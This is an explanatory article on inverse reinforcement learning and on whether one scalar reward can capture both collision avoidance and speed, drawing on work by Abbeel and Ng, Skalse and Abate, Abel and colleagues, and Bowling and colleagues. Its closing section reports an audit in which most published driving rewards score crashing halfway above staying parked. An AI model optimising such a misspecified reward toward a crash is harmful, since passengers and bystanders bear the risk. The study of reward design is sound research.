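# Can one fixed reward capture several goals? Learning to drive both without collisions and fast

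## How is a reward learned from driving, and why might there be more than one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high total of a numerical score, called the reward, which a person must define first. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with recordings of a person doing the task and looks for a reward function that would explain what the person did. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, though economists had already been estimating people's preferences from their sequences of choices for more than a decade. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function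 with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Driving suits the method because good driving is easy to demonstrate but hard to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a driver cares about: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and far from pedestrians, driving at a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They say that although they can both drive, neither could confidently state the weights that would combine these into a reward function.

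Most work on IRL assumes that one reward function lies behind all the recordings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026), for example, assumes that the data come from a single expert policy. This is a strong assumption for real driving. One driver wants above all to avoid collisions, another wants to arrive quickly, and most want some of both. The same person may also want different things on a Monday morning than on a Sunday with children in the car. Whether one reward can cover these differences depends on what kind of variation the recordings contain, and distinguishing the kinds requires some formal tools.

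### A car on a three-lane highway

In a model of a car on a three-lane highway, the *state* is what the model records about the present moment, such as the car's lane, its speed and the distance to the nearest car ahead. An *action* is something the driver can do next, such as change lanes, brake or accelerate. The same action can lead to different states, because the car ahead may brake or another car may pull out, so the model assigns a probability to each possible next state.

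A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Part of a policy might read: in the right lane, two car lengths behind a lorry, move to the middle lane with probability 0.9. A *reward function* gives a number to each state and action, such as −100 for a collision and −1 for every second on the road. The *return* of a trip is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count somewhat less:

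G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Traffic is partly random, so the same policy earns different returns on different days. Its value is the average, or expected, return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. The states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the model leaves the passenger's hurry out of the state, no reward function defined on those states can depend on it.

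Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, give an example of a hand-written reward for a car merging onto a congested freeway. The designer might give +1 to any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car it has to follow, and −1 to any action that widens the difference. This reward covers only speed matching, so the designer would have to add and tune more terms for each of the gaps to the cars in front and behind.

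### From recordings to weights

IRL shrinks the search by assuming a form for the reward. The designer picks some *features*, quantities φ₁, φ₂, … that the model can measure in each state, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The learner, meaning the algorithm that does the inferring, then has only the weights to find.

Suppose a slow lorry blocks the right lane until its exit. A driver who stays behind it loses 40 seconds, while one who pulls out loses no time but passes close to a car in the next lane. The two features are seconds lost and close passes. A driver who pulls out three times in four averages 10 seconds lost and 0.75 close passes per lorry. These averages are the *feature expectations* of the driver's policy, written μ (over a long trip, the sums are discounted in the same way as the return). If the weights w are −0.05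 per second lost and −1 per close pass, the policy's value is −0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25 per lorry. In general, a policy's value is w·μ, the sum of each weight times the matching average.

Abbeel and Ng build their method on this identity. If the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's, then the values of the two policies differ by at most ε under *every* set of weights of length 1 or less. The demonstrator's own weights are among these. The learner can therefore drive about as well as the demonstrator, by the demonstrator's standard, without ever finding out what the standard is. The search goes like this:

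1. Start from any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

In each round, the algorithm guesses a reward on which the demonstrator scores well, then computes how a car would drive to maximize that reward. If the car drives differently from the demonstrator, the algorithm uses the difference to adjust its next guess. Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, which grows only slightly faster than the number of features. It produces a collection of policies, at least one of which is as good as the demonstrator to within ε. The designer can choose one policy, or have the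 car pick one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities set so that the average feature values match the demonstrator's.

### Five ways to drive, one at a time

Abbeel and Ng tried the method in a simulator of a three-lane highway. Their car always travelled at 25 metres per second (56 miles an hour), faster than all the other traffic. It had five actions: steer to one of the three lanes, or drive off the road on the left or right. Five features recorded which of the three lanes or two verges the car was in. Another ten recorded the distance to the closest car in its lane, from seven car lengths on one side to two on the other, where zero meant a collision. One of the researchers drove each style for two minutes, giving 1,200 samples at ten per second. The algorithm then ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

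Two of the five styles avoided collisions. The "nice" driver made avoiding them its first priority and otherwise preferred the right lane, while the "right lane nice" driver kept to the right lane and left the road to get around cars. Two other styles sought collisions. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible, and the "right lane nasty" driver stayed on the right verge and moved onto the road to hit cars in the right lane. The fifth driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars.

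| Style | Share of time in collision, demonstrator | Share of time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.2340 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.1079 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.0094 |

The learned policies also reproduced the demonstrators' use of lanes, though less exactly. The "right lane nice" demonstrator spent 29 percent of the time on the right verge, and the learned policy spent 26 percent. Abbeel and Ng claim only that the algorithm could "qualitatively" mimic each style. They could hardly claim more, because nobody had written down a true reward to score the result against.

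The experiment is of limited use for the question of driving both safely and fast, because speed never varied and no style could aim at being fast. A careful driver gave up its position on the road, not its speed, to avoid a crash. The data were also already separated by style, which traffic recordings would not be. The algorithm ran separately on two minutes of driving in each of five styles, so it learned five rewards without having to discover that there was more than one style.

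### Choosing among policies that match

Matching averages does not settle how to drive. A car that spends 60 percent of every trip in the right lane has the same lane averages as a car that spends six trips in ten entirely in the right lane and never enters it on the other four. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing. Among all probability distributions over whole trajectories that match the demonstrated features, take the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the one that is least committed to any particular trajectory beyond what the match requires. That distribution has a simple form:

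P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w)

Here ζ is a trajectory, f(ζ) holds its feature totals, and Z(w) is the sum of the numerators over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one whose reward is higher by 1 is e (about 2.7) times as likely. The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. When traffic makes outcomes random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on how people behave.

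To fit the weights, the learner makes the recorded trajectories as probable as it can. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is a difference of two averages:

gradient = demonstrated features − features expected under the current weights

In the lorry example, both weights start at zero. The formula then gives staying and pulling out equal probability, so the expected features are 20 seconds lost and 0.5 close passes. The demonstrator averages 10 seconds lost and 0.75 close passes, so the gradient is −10 for seconds and +0.25 for close passes. The first step makes the weight on lost seconds negative and, oddly, the weight on close passes slightly positive, because the driver who saved time also made more close passes. The weights stop changing when the two sets of averages match, which happens when the total reward for pulling out is ln 3, or about 1.10,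 higher than for staying.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this with twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They treated more than 300,000 road segments as states. The 22 features covered road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the most probable route under the fitted model shared on average 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that assumed the fastest route. This modest gain is some evidence that travel time alone does not explain how cab drivers choose routes.

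### One driver, many rewards

In the lorry example, many pairs of weights give the reward difference of 1.10 that the fit requires. A driver who does not mind close passes and counts each lost second as −0.0275 pulls out three times in four (40 × 0.0275 = 1.10). So does a driver who counts each close pass as −1 and each lost second as −0.0525 (40 × 0.0525 − 1 = 1.10). Recordings from this road cannot distinguish the two drivers, however many are collected.

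This is called *reward ambiguity*, and Ng and Russell had already encountered it when describing all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Arora and Doshi note that, in the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so explains any driving. The maximum-entropy model rules out that reward, since zero weights would mean pulling out half the time, but a large family of rewards remains. Kang proves that behaviour determines the reward only up to a *potential*, an arbitrary number attached to each state. This result goes back to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar. Suppose we attach 5 to the middle lane. We then add γ × 5 to the reward for every action that ends there and subtract 5 from the reward for every action that starts there. Over a whole trip these changes cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting lane, so the best way to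 drive stays the same. But an engineer reading the new table of rewards would conclude that the driver strongly prefers moving into the middle lane.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, determine exactly how ambiguous the reward is. If a demonstrator always acts optimally, the demonstrations show only which actions are best, so they can't distinguish between rewards that make the same actions best. A maximum-entropy demonstrator reveals more, because it also takes worse actions, and how often it takes them shows how much worse they are. Even these frequencies leave the choice of potential open, and reward can still be moved between possible next states as long as the average stays the same.

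Often the engineer can use any of the candidate rewards, because they all lead to the same driving if the car stays on the road where the demonstrations took place. On a different road, they can lead to different driving. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learned reward may depend on the next state, it can be practically anything in situations where the driver's actions have different effects on the new road. For example, behind a lorry that turns off after 20 seconds, the driver who is indifferent to close passes pulls out 63 percent of the time, while the one who minds them does so 51 percent of the time.

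The same calculation shows that recordings from the second road would distinguish the two drivers. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. Their own method asks the expert to demonstrate under the conditions it expects to be most informative about the parts of the reward that the data have not yet determined. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The approach suits a driving simulator, where the road surface is easy to change and needing fewer demonstrations saves a skilled driver's time.

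### Four situations that look alike

Now suppose that nobody knows who made the recordings. They show cars pulling out from behind the lorry three times in four, with an average of 10 seconds lost and 0.75 close passes. At least four explanations could fit this pattern, and people who say that driving has "several rewards" may mean any of them.

The recordings may come from one driver with one settled goal and still not determine the weights in her reward, which is another case of reward ambiguity. Recordings from a second road would show whether she minds close passes. Learning several rewards would not help here, because the learner already has too many candidates for a single driver.

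Or the difficulty may seem to be that she wants two things, to save time and to keep her distance. If she trades them at a steady rate, though, this is one goal, and one reward function with two terms describes it. Ziebart and colleagues think of their cab drivers this way, as people who strike some balance between time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance. The designer's job is then to choose the right features and estimate the weights well. (Whether a weighted sum can express a goal under which no saving of time makes up for a collision is a harder matter.)

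Alternatively, three in four drivers may be in a hurry and always pull out, while the fourth never does. The averages are the same as before, so the maximum-entropy fit is also the same. It describes a driver who sometimes pulls out and sometimes doesn't, although no driver on this road behaves that way. In this case there really is more than one reward, and the remedy is to sort the recordings by goal and learn a reward for each group. This was easy for Abbeel and Ng because they knew which driving style each two-minute recording showed. Ziebart and colleagues did not separate their 25 cab drivers and estimated a "collective utility function".

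Finally, a single driver may pull out on dry days and stay put in the rain, on a road where it rains one day in four. Sorting the data by driver doesn't help here, since there is only one. The learner needs data on the rain, and the reward has to depend on it. Ziebart and colleagues left time of day and weather to future work, giving the examples of a road that drivers avoid only at rush hour and a steep one that they avoid in winter. A driver like this also complicates the remedy for ambiguity. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert has the same reward under all conditions, but a wet road introduced to help identify that reward may change what the driver wants.

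## Can one reward express "no collisions, and otherwise as fast as possible"?

A passenger asks a driverless taxi to take her to the airport with no collisions, and otherwise as fast as possible. Suppose the car can drive the route in three ways, or choose between two of them by coin toss before each trip. The collision rates here are far higher than on real roads, to keep the arithmetic simple.

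| Way of driving | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Minutes | Cost at w = 3 | Cost at w = 5 | Cost at w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Moderate | 1 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 33 |
| Fast | 2 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Coin toss between Careful and Fast | 1 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 32 |

One way to fit both wishes into a single reward is to charge the car for minutes and for collisions:

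cost = minutes + w × collisions

The reward is the negative of the cost. Researchers call this combination *scalarisation*. The weight w is the number of minutes the designer would add to every trip to prevent one collision per 1,000 trips. With w = 5, one collision counts as much as 5,000 minutes of travel time, or about three and a half days. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that once the weights are fixed, maximising several rewards is the same as maximising their weighted sum.

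No weight makes the car choose Moderate, though. Moving from Careful to Moderate saves 4 minutes but adds one collision, so Moderate scores at least as well as Careful only if w is at most 4. Moving from Moderate to Fast saves another 6 minutes and adds one more collision, so Moderate scores at least as well as Fast only if w is at least 6. Any weight low enough for Moderate to match Careful therefore makes Fast better than both.

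*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the general pattern. Moderate is on the *Pareto front* because neither of the other two ways of driving is both safer and faster. But it lies in a concave part of the front, a dent, and no linear weighting will favour an option there. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the same point about large AI models trained on a single score. It also objects that in a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can make up for a breach of safety or privacy, which ought to be non-negotiable.

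A taxi firm that looks only at averages can drop Moderate, because the coin toss has as few collisions and is a minute faster. A passenger might still object to the coin toss, because she won't know whether she will arrive in 20 or 30 minutes, and half the time her ride will have twice Moderate's risk of a collision.

Suppose the firm sets a limit of one collision per 1,000 trips and wants to be as fast as possible within it. The best policy is then the even coin toss, but no weight makes the reward favor it. The reward is highest for always driving Fast if the weight is below 5, and for always driving Careful if it is above 5. At exactly 5, Careful, Fast and every mixture of the two have the same total penalty, 30, so the coin toss scores no better than always driving Fast, which leads to two collisions per 1,000 trips.

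People who disagree about whether one reward can express what the passenger or the firm wants often have different tests in mind. The reward might have to make one chosen policy the best, separate acceptable policies from the rest, or put every policy in the right order.

### Making one policy the best

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that it is easy to make any single *deterministic stationary* policy optimal, meaning any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. Any departure from the policy then lowers the total reward, so the policy is optimal. A designer could use such a reward to make Moderate optimal, which no weighting of minutes and collisions can do.

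Skalse and Abate call this version of the problem "rather trivial". The designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward, and someone who knows that does not need reinforcement learning. The reward also does not encode why Moderate was a good choice, so it does not help on a new road.

The trick doesn't work for the coin toss. If a random mixture of two policies earns the highest possible expected reward, so does each policy alone, since otherwise the car could do better by dropping the worse one. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no reward of this kind can make the *only* optimal policy.

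A single reward can express the passenger's own request if she means that avoiding collisions comes first and speed matters only between equally safe options. She then wants Careful, which any w above 5 selects. The same approach works in any model with finitely many states and actions. Such a model has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap in collisions between policies that differ on them, and a large enough weight makes that gap outweigh any time saved. A suitable weight therefore exists, though the designer may not know how small the gap is.

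### Separating acceptable driving from the rest

A passenger might find several ways of driving acceptable instead of having one best policy in mind. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this situation by imagining a designer who wants to convey a task to a learning agent using only a Markov reward, which depends on the current step and nothing earlier. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

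Their central counterexample can be restated as a driving problem. A car comes up behind two slow lorries, one after the other. Alice wants it to overtake exactly one of them and doesn't mind which. Let a be the extra reward for overtaking the first lorry and b the extra reward for overtaking the second. Overtaking only the first earns a, overtaking only the second earns b, overtaking both earns a + b, and overtaking neither earns 0. Both acceptable policies must be optimal, so a = b. They must do at least as well as overtaking both, so b cannot be positive. They must also do at least as well as overtaking neither, so b cannot be negative. Therefore a and b are both zero, and all four policies earn the same reward.

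The difficulty is that the value of overtaking the second lorry depends on what the car did at the first, which the state does not include. Abel and colleagues give the similar example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

Alice can express more tasks if she doesn't require all acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose she wants the car to overtake *at most* one of two lorries. No reward can make the three acceptable policies tie for first place unless the fourth, overtaking both, ties with them. But a penalty of 1 for each overtaking gives the acceptable policies 0, −1 and −1, all better than the −2 for overtaking both. Abel and colleagues call this looser standard the "range" version, and a reward can express some tasks only in this way.

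They also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. For each acceptable policy, the algorithm calculates how often the car would visit each state, with later visits discounted. It does the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming to find a reward that gives all acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a lower one, with the widest possible margin between them. If no reward achieves a positive margin, no suitable reward exists.

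Abel and colleagues ran the test on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting. In nearly all settings, no reward could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The counterexamples are therefore not isolated oddities, but these shares can't be used to estimate how often driving goals fail the test, because random sets of policies are not much like tasks that anyone would want done.

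Another theorem matters when a reward is learned on one road and used on another. Alice may have a task that one reward expresses on a dry road and another expresses on a wet road, but that no single reward expresses on both. If she does not know where Bob will drive, she may be unable to write his reward.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks what Alice gains by using several rewards, each with a minimum that an acceptable policy must reach. Two rewards are enough for the two lorries. One counts overtakings and must come to at least 1, while the other counts them negatively and must come to at least −1, so the count must be exactly 1. Miura proves that thresholds like these can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, provided no acceptable policy visits states and takes actions with exactly the same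 frequencies as an unacceptable one.

Random policies are harder to classify as acceptable or unacceptable. A driver who tosses a coin at each lorry to decide whether to overtake does so once per trip on average, so she passes both thresholds, even though she overtakes twice or not at all on half of her trips. Adding more thresholds would not exclude her policy. Under Miura's general condition, thresholds cannot exclude a policy whose visit frequencies are a mixture of those of acceptable policies, and hers are an even mixture of "first lorry only" and "second lorry only".

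The taxi firm's limit is simple by this standard. A reward that counts only collisions, with a threshold of one per 1,000 trips, separates every acceptable policy from every unacceptable one, including those that use coin tosses. But it doesn't reward the car for driving faster once it meets the collision limit, because Miura's formulation doesn't rank acceptable policies.

### Putting every policy in the right order

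Skalse and Abate use a stricter standard, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, not just the best one. Their reason is that training in a complicated environment seldom finds the optimal policy, so the reward needs to correctly compare the imperfect policies that training does produce.

Suppose a designer has several reward functions, such as one for collisions and one for travel time, and a rule that ranks policies by their expected total of each reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward on the same states can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does.

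This is because a policy's value, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, is a weighted sum of averages, here the average discounted number of visits to each pair of state and action. The totals for collisions and minutes are linear functions of the same visits. If the ranking depends only on those totals, two policies with the same totals must have the same value. The value is then a linear function of the visits that depends only on the totals, so it must be a weighted sum of the totals. The result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining individuals' preferences into a group's.

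The passenger's request has two natural readings that are not weighted sums. One is a *lexicographic order*, which ranks policies by collisions and uses minutes only to break ties. Skalse and Abate show that no single reward can reproduce such an order if at least two of the rewards being combined are neither trivial, equivalent nor opposite. A trivial reward gives all policies the same value, equivalent rewards rank them identically, and opposite rewards rank them in reverse. The rewards for safety and speed would be opposite if every gain in speed brought a matching loss of safety. Policies that tied on collisions would then also tie on minutes, so a reward for avoiding collisions would be enough.

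A *constrained* problem sets a threshold on one reward. Policies that miss the threshold rank by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it rank by the other reward. A single reward fails here too, except in three cases: the two rewards are equivalent, so either will do; every policy meets the threshold, so only travel time matters; or no policy does better than the threshold, so only collisions matter. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for judging a policy by its worst score and for counting how many thresholds it meets.

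In the airport example, a weighted sum with w = 7 puts the three pure options in the lexicographic order (Careful, Moderate, Fast) but misranks some mixtures. If the car drives Fast on 50.5 percent of trips and Careful on the rest, it has 1.01 collisions per 1,000 trips and averages 24.95 minutes. The passenger would rank this below Moderate, which has slightly fewer collisions, but a weighted sum ranks it above Moderate even at w = 100. Raising w to 1,000 corrects this error but leaves similar ones between policies with smaller differences in collisions. Since no two policies here differ by more than 10 minutes, the sum can misrank a pair only if their collision rates differ by less than 10/w per 1,000 trips. At w = 1,000 that is 0.01 collisions per 1,000 trips, which few passengers would notice.

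The firm's limit leads to a much larger error. The firm wants the policy that has one collision and takes 25 minutes. As w passes 5, the best policy under the reward jumps from two collisions to none, and refining the weight does not bring it closer to one. Skalse and Abate leave open how badly a weighted sum can approximate another objective in general.

Their theorem limits what one reward can express, not what a car can learn to do. Researchers have built algorithms that pursue lexicographic and constrained objectives directly, and Skalse and Abate sketch one for any objective that varies smoothly with the separate totals. The 2026 work on concave utility belongs to this line: it optimises a function of how often a policy visits each state and action, and includes among its examples a penalised form of safety-constrained learning. For the taxi, the firm could add 10 minutes for every collision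 *above* one per 1,000 trips:

cost = average minutes + 10 × (average collisions beyond 1)

Careful then costs 30, Moderate 26, Fast 30 and the coin toss 25, so the coin toss is the cheapest. The charge depends on the average over many trips, so the firm cannot calculate it by adding up a separate bill for each trip. It is therefore not a reward in the usual sense.

### Is a single reward enough for any goal?

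Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, an idea known as the *reward hypothesis*. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that intelligence and all its abilities could come from maximising reward. Vamplew and colleagues quote them as saying that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and a preference for or against risk. Silver and colleagues regarded learning with several objectives as a special case that a solution to the general problem would cover.

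Vamplew and colleagues reply that lists of rewards are the more general case. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but not the reverse. They accept that a weighted sum turns several objectives into one number, but object that an agent may want a trade-off that no weighting selects, or a lexicographic order that no single number represents. An agent that keeps its rewards separate can also learn about goals it is not currently pursuing, and switch quickly when its priorities change. A taxi trained on a single reward would have to learn again if the firm changed w, while one that had learned about collisions and minutes separately could reuse what it knew. As biological support, they note that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, which work on different time scales.

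Silver and colleagues are plainly right about weighted combinations, but Skalse and Abate's other main theorem counts against them on risk. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this preference by making each extra unit of reward worth a little less than the last. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no second Markovian reward can transform the first one's totals in this way for all conceivable trajectories; it can only rescale or shift them. A designer who knows the environment in detail can sometimes get around this, but the resulting reward may fail in another environment.

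The two camps are not as separate as the titles suggest. Singh and Precup also worked with Abel on the proof that some tasks have no Markov reward, and Abel and Dabney later joined an attempt to work out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. In that study, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything that the agent observes and does. When chance is involved, the preferences are between probability distributions over histories. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences obey five axioms:

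- *Completeness*: of any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in a circle.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

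The first four axioms come from the theory of expected utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. By themselves, they guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the whole history so far. The last axiom makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest step alone.

Bowling and colleagues use an autonomous taxi between an airport and a university as an example of a task with several objectives: safety, timeliness and energy use. They show with a small decision problem that constrained goals can violate both Independence and Continuity, and the airport trip violates both too. Under a limit of one collision, Moderate is better than Fast, because Fast exceeds the limit. Mixing each half and half with Careful reverses this preference, which Independence forbids. Careful and Moderate together average half a collision and 28 minutes, while Careful and Fast average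 one collision, which is within the limit, and 25 minutes. The trip also violates Continuity. The half-and-half mixture of Careful and Fast is better than Moderate, and Moderate is better than Fast, so Continuity requires some combination of that mixture and Fast to be exactly as good as Moderate. None is, because adding any amount of Fast to the mixture exceeds the limit.

Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the goal or in the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues say that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but fault the hypothesis. They argue that an animal gathering food within a "survival budget" of risk has a real goal, which is to respect a limit rather than maximise a quantity. They also deny Completeness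 for evolution as a whole, since nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. Even if they are right about evolution, that second argument matters less for a taxi firm, which has to choose between ways of driving.

The reversal looks reasonable for the firm because its limit applies to the whole fleet, so it can tolerate Fast on half of its trips but not on all of them. It would be strange in a passenger thinking only about her own trip.

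In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study goals that break only Continuity. Building on a 1954 theorem of Hausner's, they show that such a goal can be expressed by a reward made of several numbers in order of priority, called a lexicographic order. Two numbers are enough under an axiom they call "Safety First", which makes any probability of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, worse than every safe option. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward when the path to it is more dangerous than the alternative, but pursues the reward from a state where both paths are equally dangerous. They find that the best policies for lexicographic goals keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning, while those for constrained problems do not. A single reward can express neither kind of goal, but lexicographic goals are a smaller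 departure from what it can express.

### Does accepting some risk settle the price?

One could defend the weighted sum by pointing to how people behave. Nobody who put safety first in Shakerinava and colleagues' sense would take a taxi to the airport for a holiday, because staying at home carries no risk of a collision. People do go, and they drive faster when they are late. So they must be willing to accept some risk to save time, and a designer would only have to find out how much risk they accept for each minute saved.

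This is a good argument against a literal lexicographic order. On a real road, two ways of driving hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so if a car used speed only to break ties, speed would almost never affect its driving. The car would crawl or never set off. Few passengers who ask for "no collisions" mean that. If these passengers have a break-even point, as the argument suggests, then Continuity holds and one obstacle to a single reward disappears.

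Each choice has a break-even point, but the rate of exchange between collisions and minutes need not be the same for all of them. Suppose the passenger will miss her flight if the trip takes more than 27 minutes. Saving the 4 minutes between Careful and Moderate matters a great deal to her, but saving the 6 minutes between Moderate and Fast doesn't matter at all. She may well want Moderate, which no fixed weight on minutes can select, because trip time is the wrong feature. Her preferences are still consistent, and a designer could describe them with a weighted sum of collisions and *missed flights*. Moderate would then win whenever she minded missing the flight more than she minded one extra collision per 1,000 trips. The coin toss would no longer compete with Moderate, because it makes her miss the flight half the time.

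This defence does not work for the firm's limit. Even with an agreed exchange rate of 5,000 minutes per collision, the reward still gives the same value to the coin toss and to driving Fast on every trip. Perhaps the firm should give up its limit and trade collisions against minutes at that rate. That position is coherent, and Independence would require it. But if a regulator imposed the limit, the firm cannot replace it with an exchange rate.

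### Giving the car a memory

Several of the failures above occur because the state leaves out information that the designer could add. In the example with the two lorries, the state can record whether the car has already overtaken one. A reward of +1 for overtaking a first time and −1 for overtaking again then gives a total of 1 to each acceptable policy and 0 to the other two. According to Bowling and colleagues, follow-up work by Abel and others showed that a simple construction of this kind resolves the counterexample. In the example of the passenger with a flight to catch, the state needs to include a clock so that the car can tell whether it is running late.

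The same fix works for some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and can then choose another 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total reward enough, it should choose the opposite of the first reward, which requires remembering it. Similarly, a passenger who wanted a predictable arrival time would have the car slow down after a run of green lights and speed up after a run of red ones. This goal violates only the last of the five axioms, and adding the past reward to the state makes that axiom hold again.

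The taxi firm's limit is harder to express. Recording the collisions so far on a trip helps little, because the limit applies to the risk the car takes, and nearly all risky trips end without a collision. Instead, the car could keep a running total of estimated risk over 1,000 trips, adding 0.002 for every trip driven Fast and 0.001 for every trip driven Moderate. The reward would penalize each minute, with an enormous further penalty if the total ever passed 1. The best plan is then to drive Fast on 500 trips and Careful on the other 500, in any order. The fleet averages 25 minutes and one expected collision per 1,000 trips, the same as with the coin, but with a single reward and no randomness. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which covers only rewards on the original states. It also changes the problem slightly, by replacing a limit on an average with a limit on the total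 over 1,000 trips.

Giving the car memory makes learning harder, because each quantity it tracks multiplies the number of states it has to learn about. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, partly because rewards that depend on the whole history become unmanageable as the history grows. The risk budget also depends on the car's own estimates of 0.002 and 0.001, which can't be checked from a single trip. No amount of memory lets a reward express a strict lexicographic order, because someone who ranks outcomes that way has no break-even point.

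A further problem for inverse reinforcement learning is that recordings of a drive seldom show what the driver is keeping count of. Suppose a driver meets the limit by driving Fast on half of her trips and Careful on the rest. An algorithm that explains her driving by weights on minutes and collisions will fit it best with w = 5. Under that reward, driving Fast on every trip is just as good, although it would give her twice as many collisions as she allows herself.

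## What happened when researchers wrote a single driving reward by hand?

Many researchers who train simulated cars by reinforcement learning write the reward by hand instead of using recordings, adding points for progress and subtracting them for a collision. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed such rewards. They collected 19 publications, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a trip. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

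### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The audit compares three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway, and in the third it never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues assume that any stakeholder would prefer leaving the car parked to a certain crash. They added up the points for each trip, without discounting, under nine of the ten rewards, leaving out the tenth because collisions seemed to be impossible in its task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. The table shows four of those seven, followed by the two that passed.

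| Task | Completed trip | Parked | Crash halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, points for distance | 1,003 | 0 | 501 |
| City driving, points for speed | 36,000 | 0 | 16,900 |
| Highway driving | 1,358 | 0 | 674 |
| Racing game | 1,065,960 | 0 | 532,980 |
| Driving through a crowd | −31 | −120 | −2,342 |
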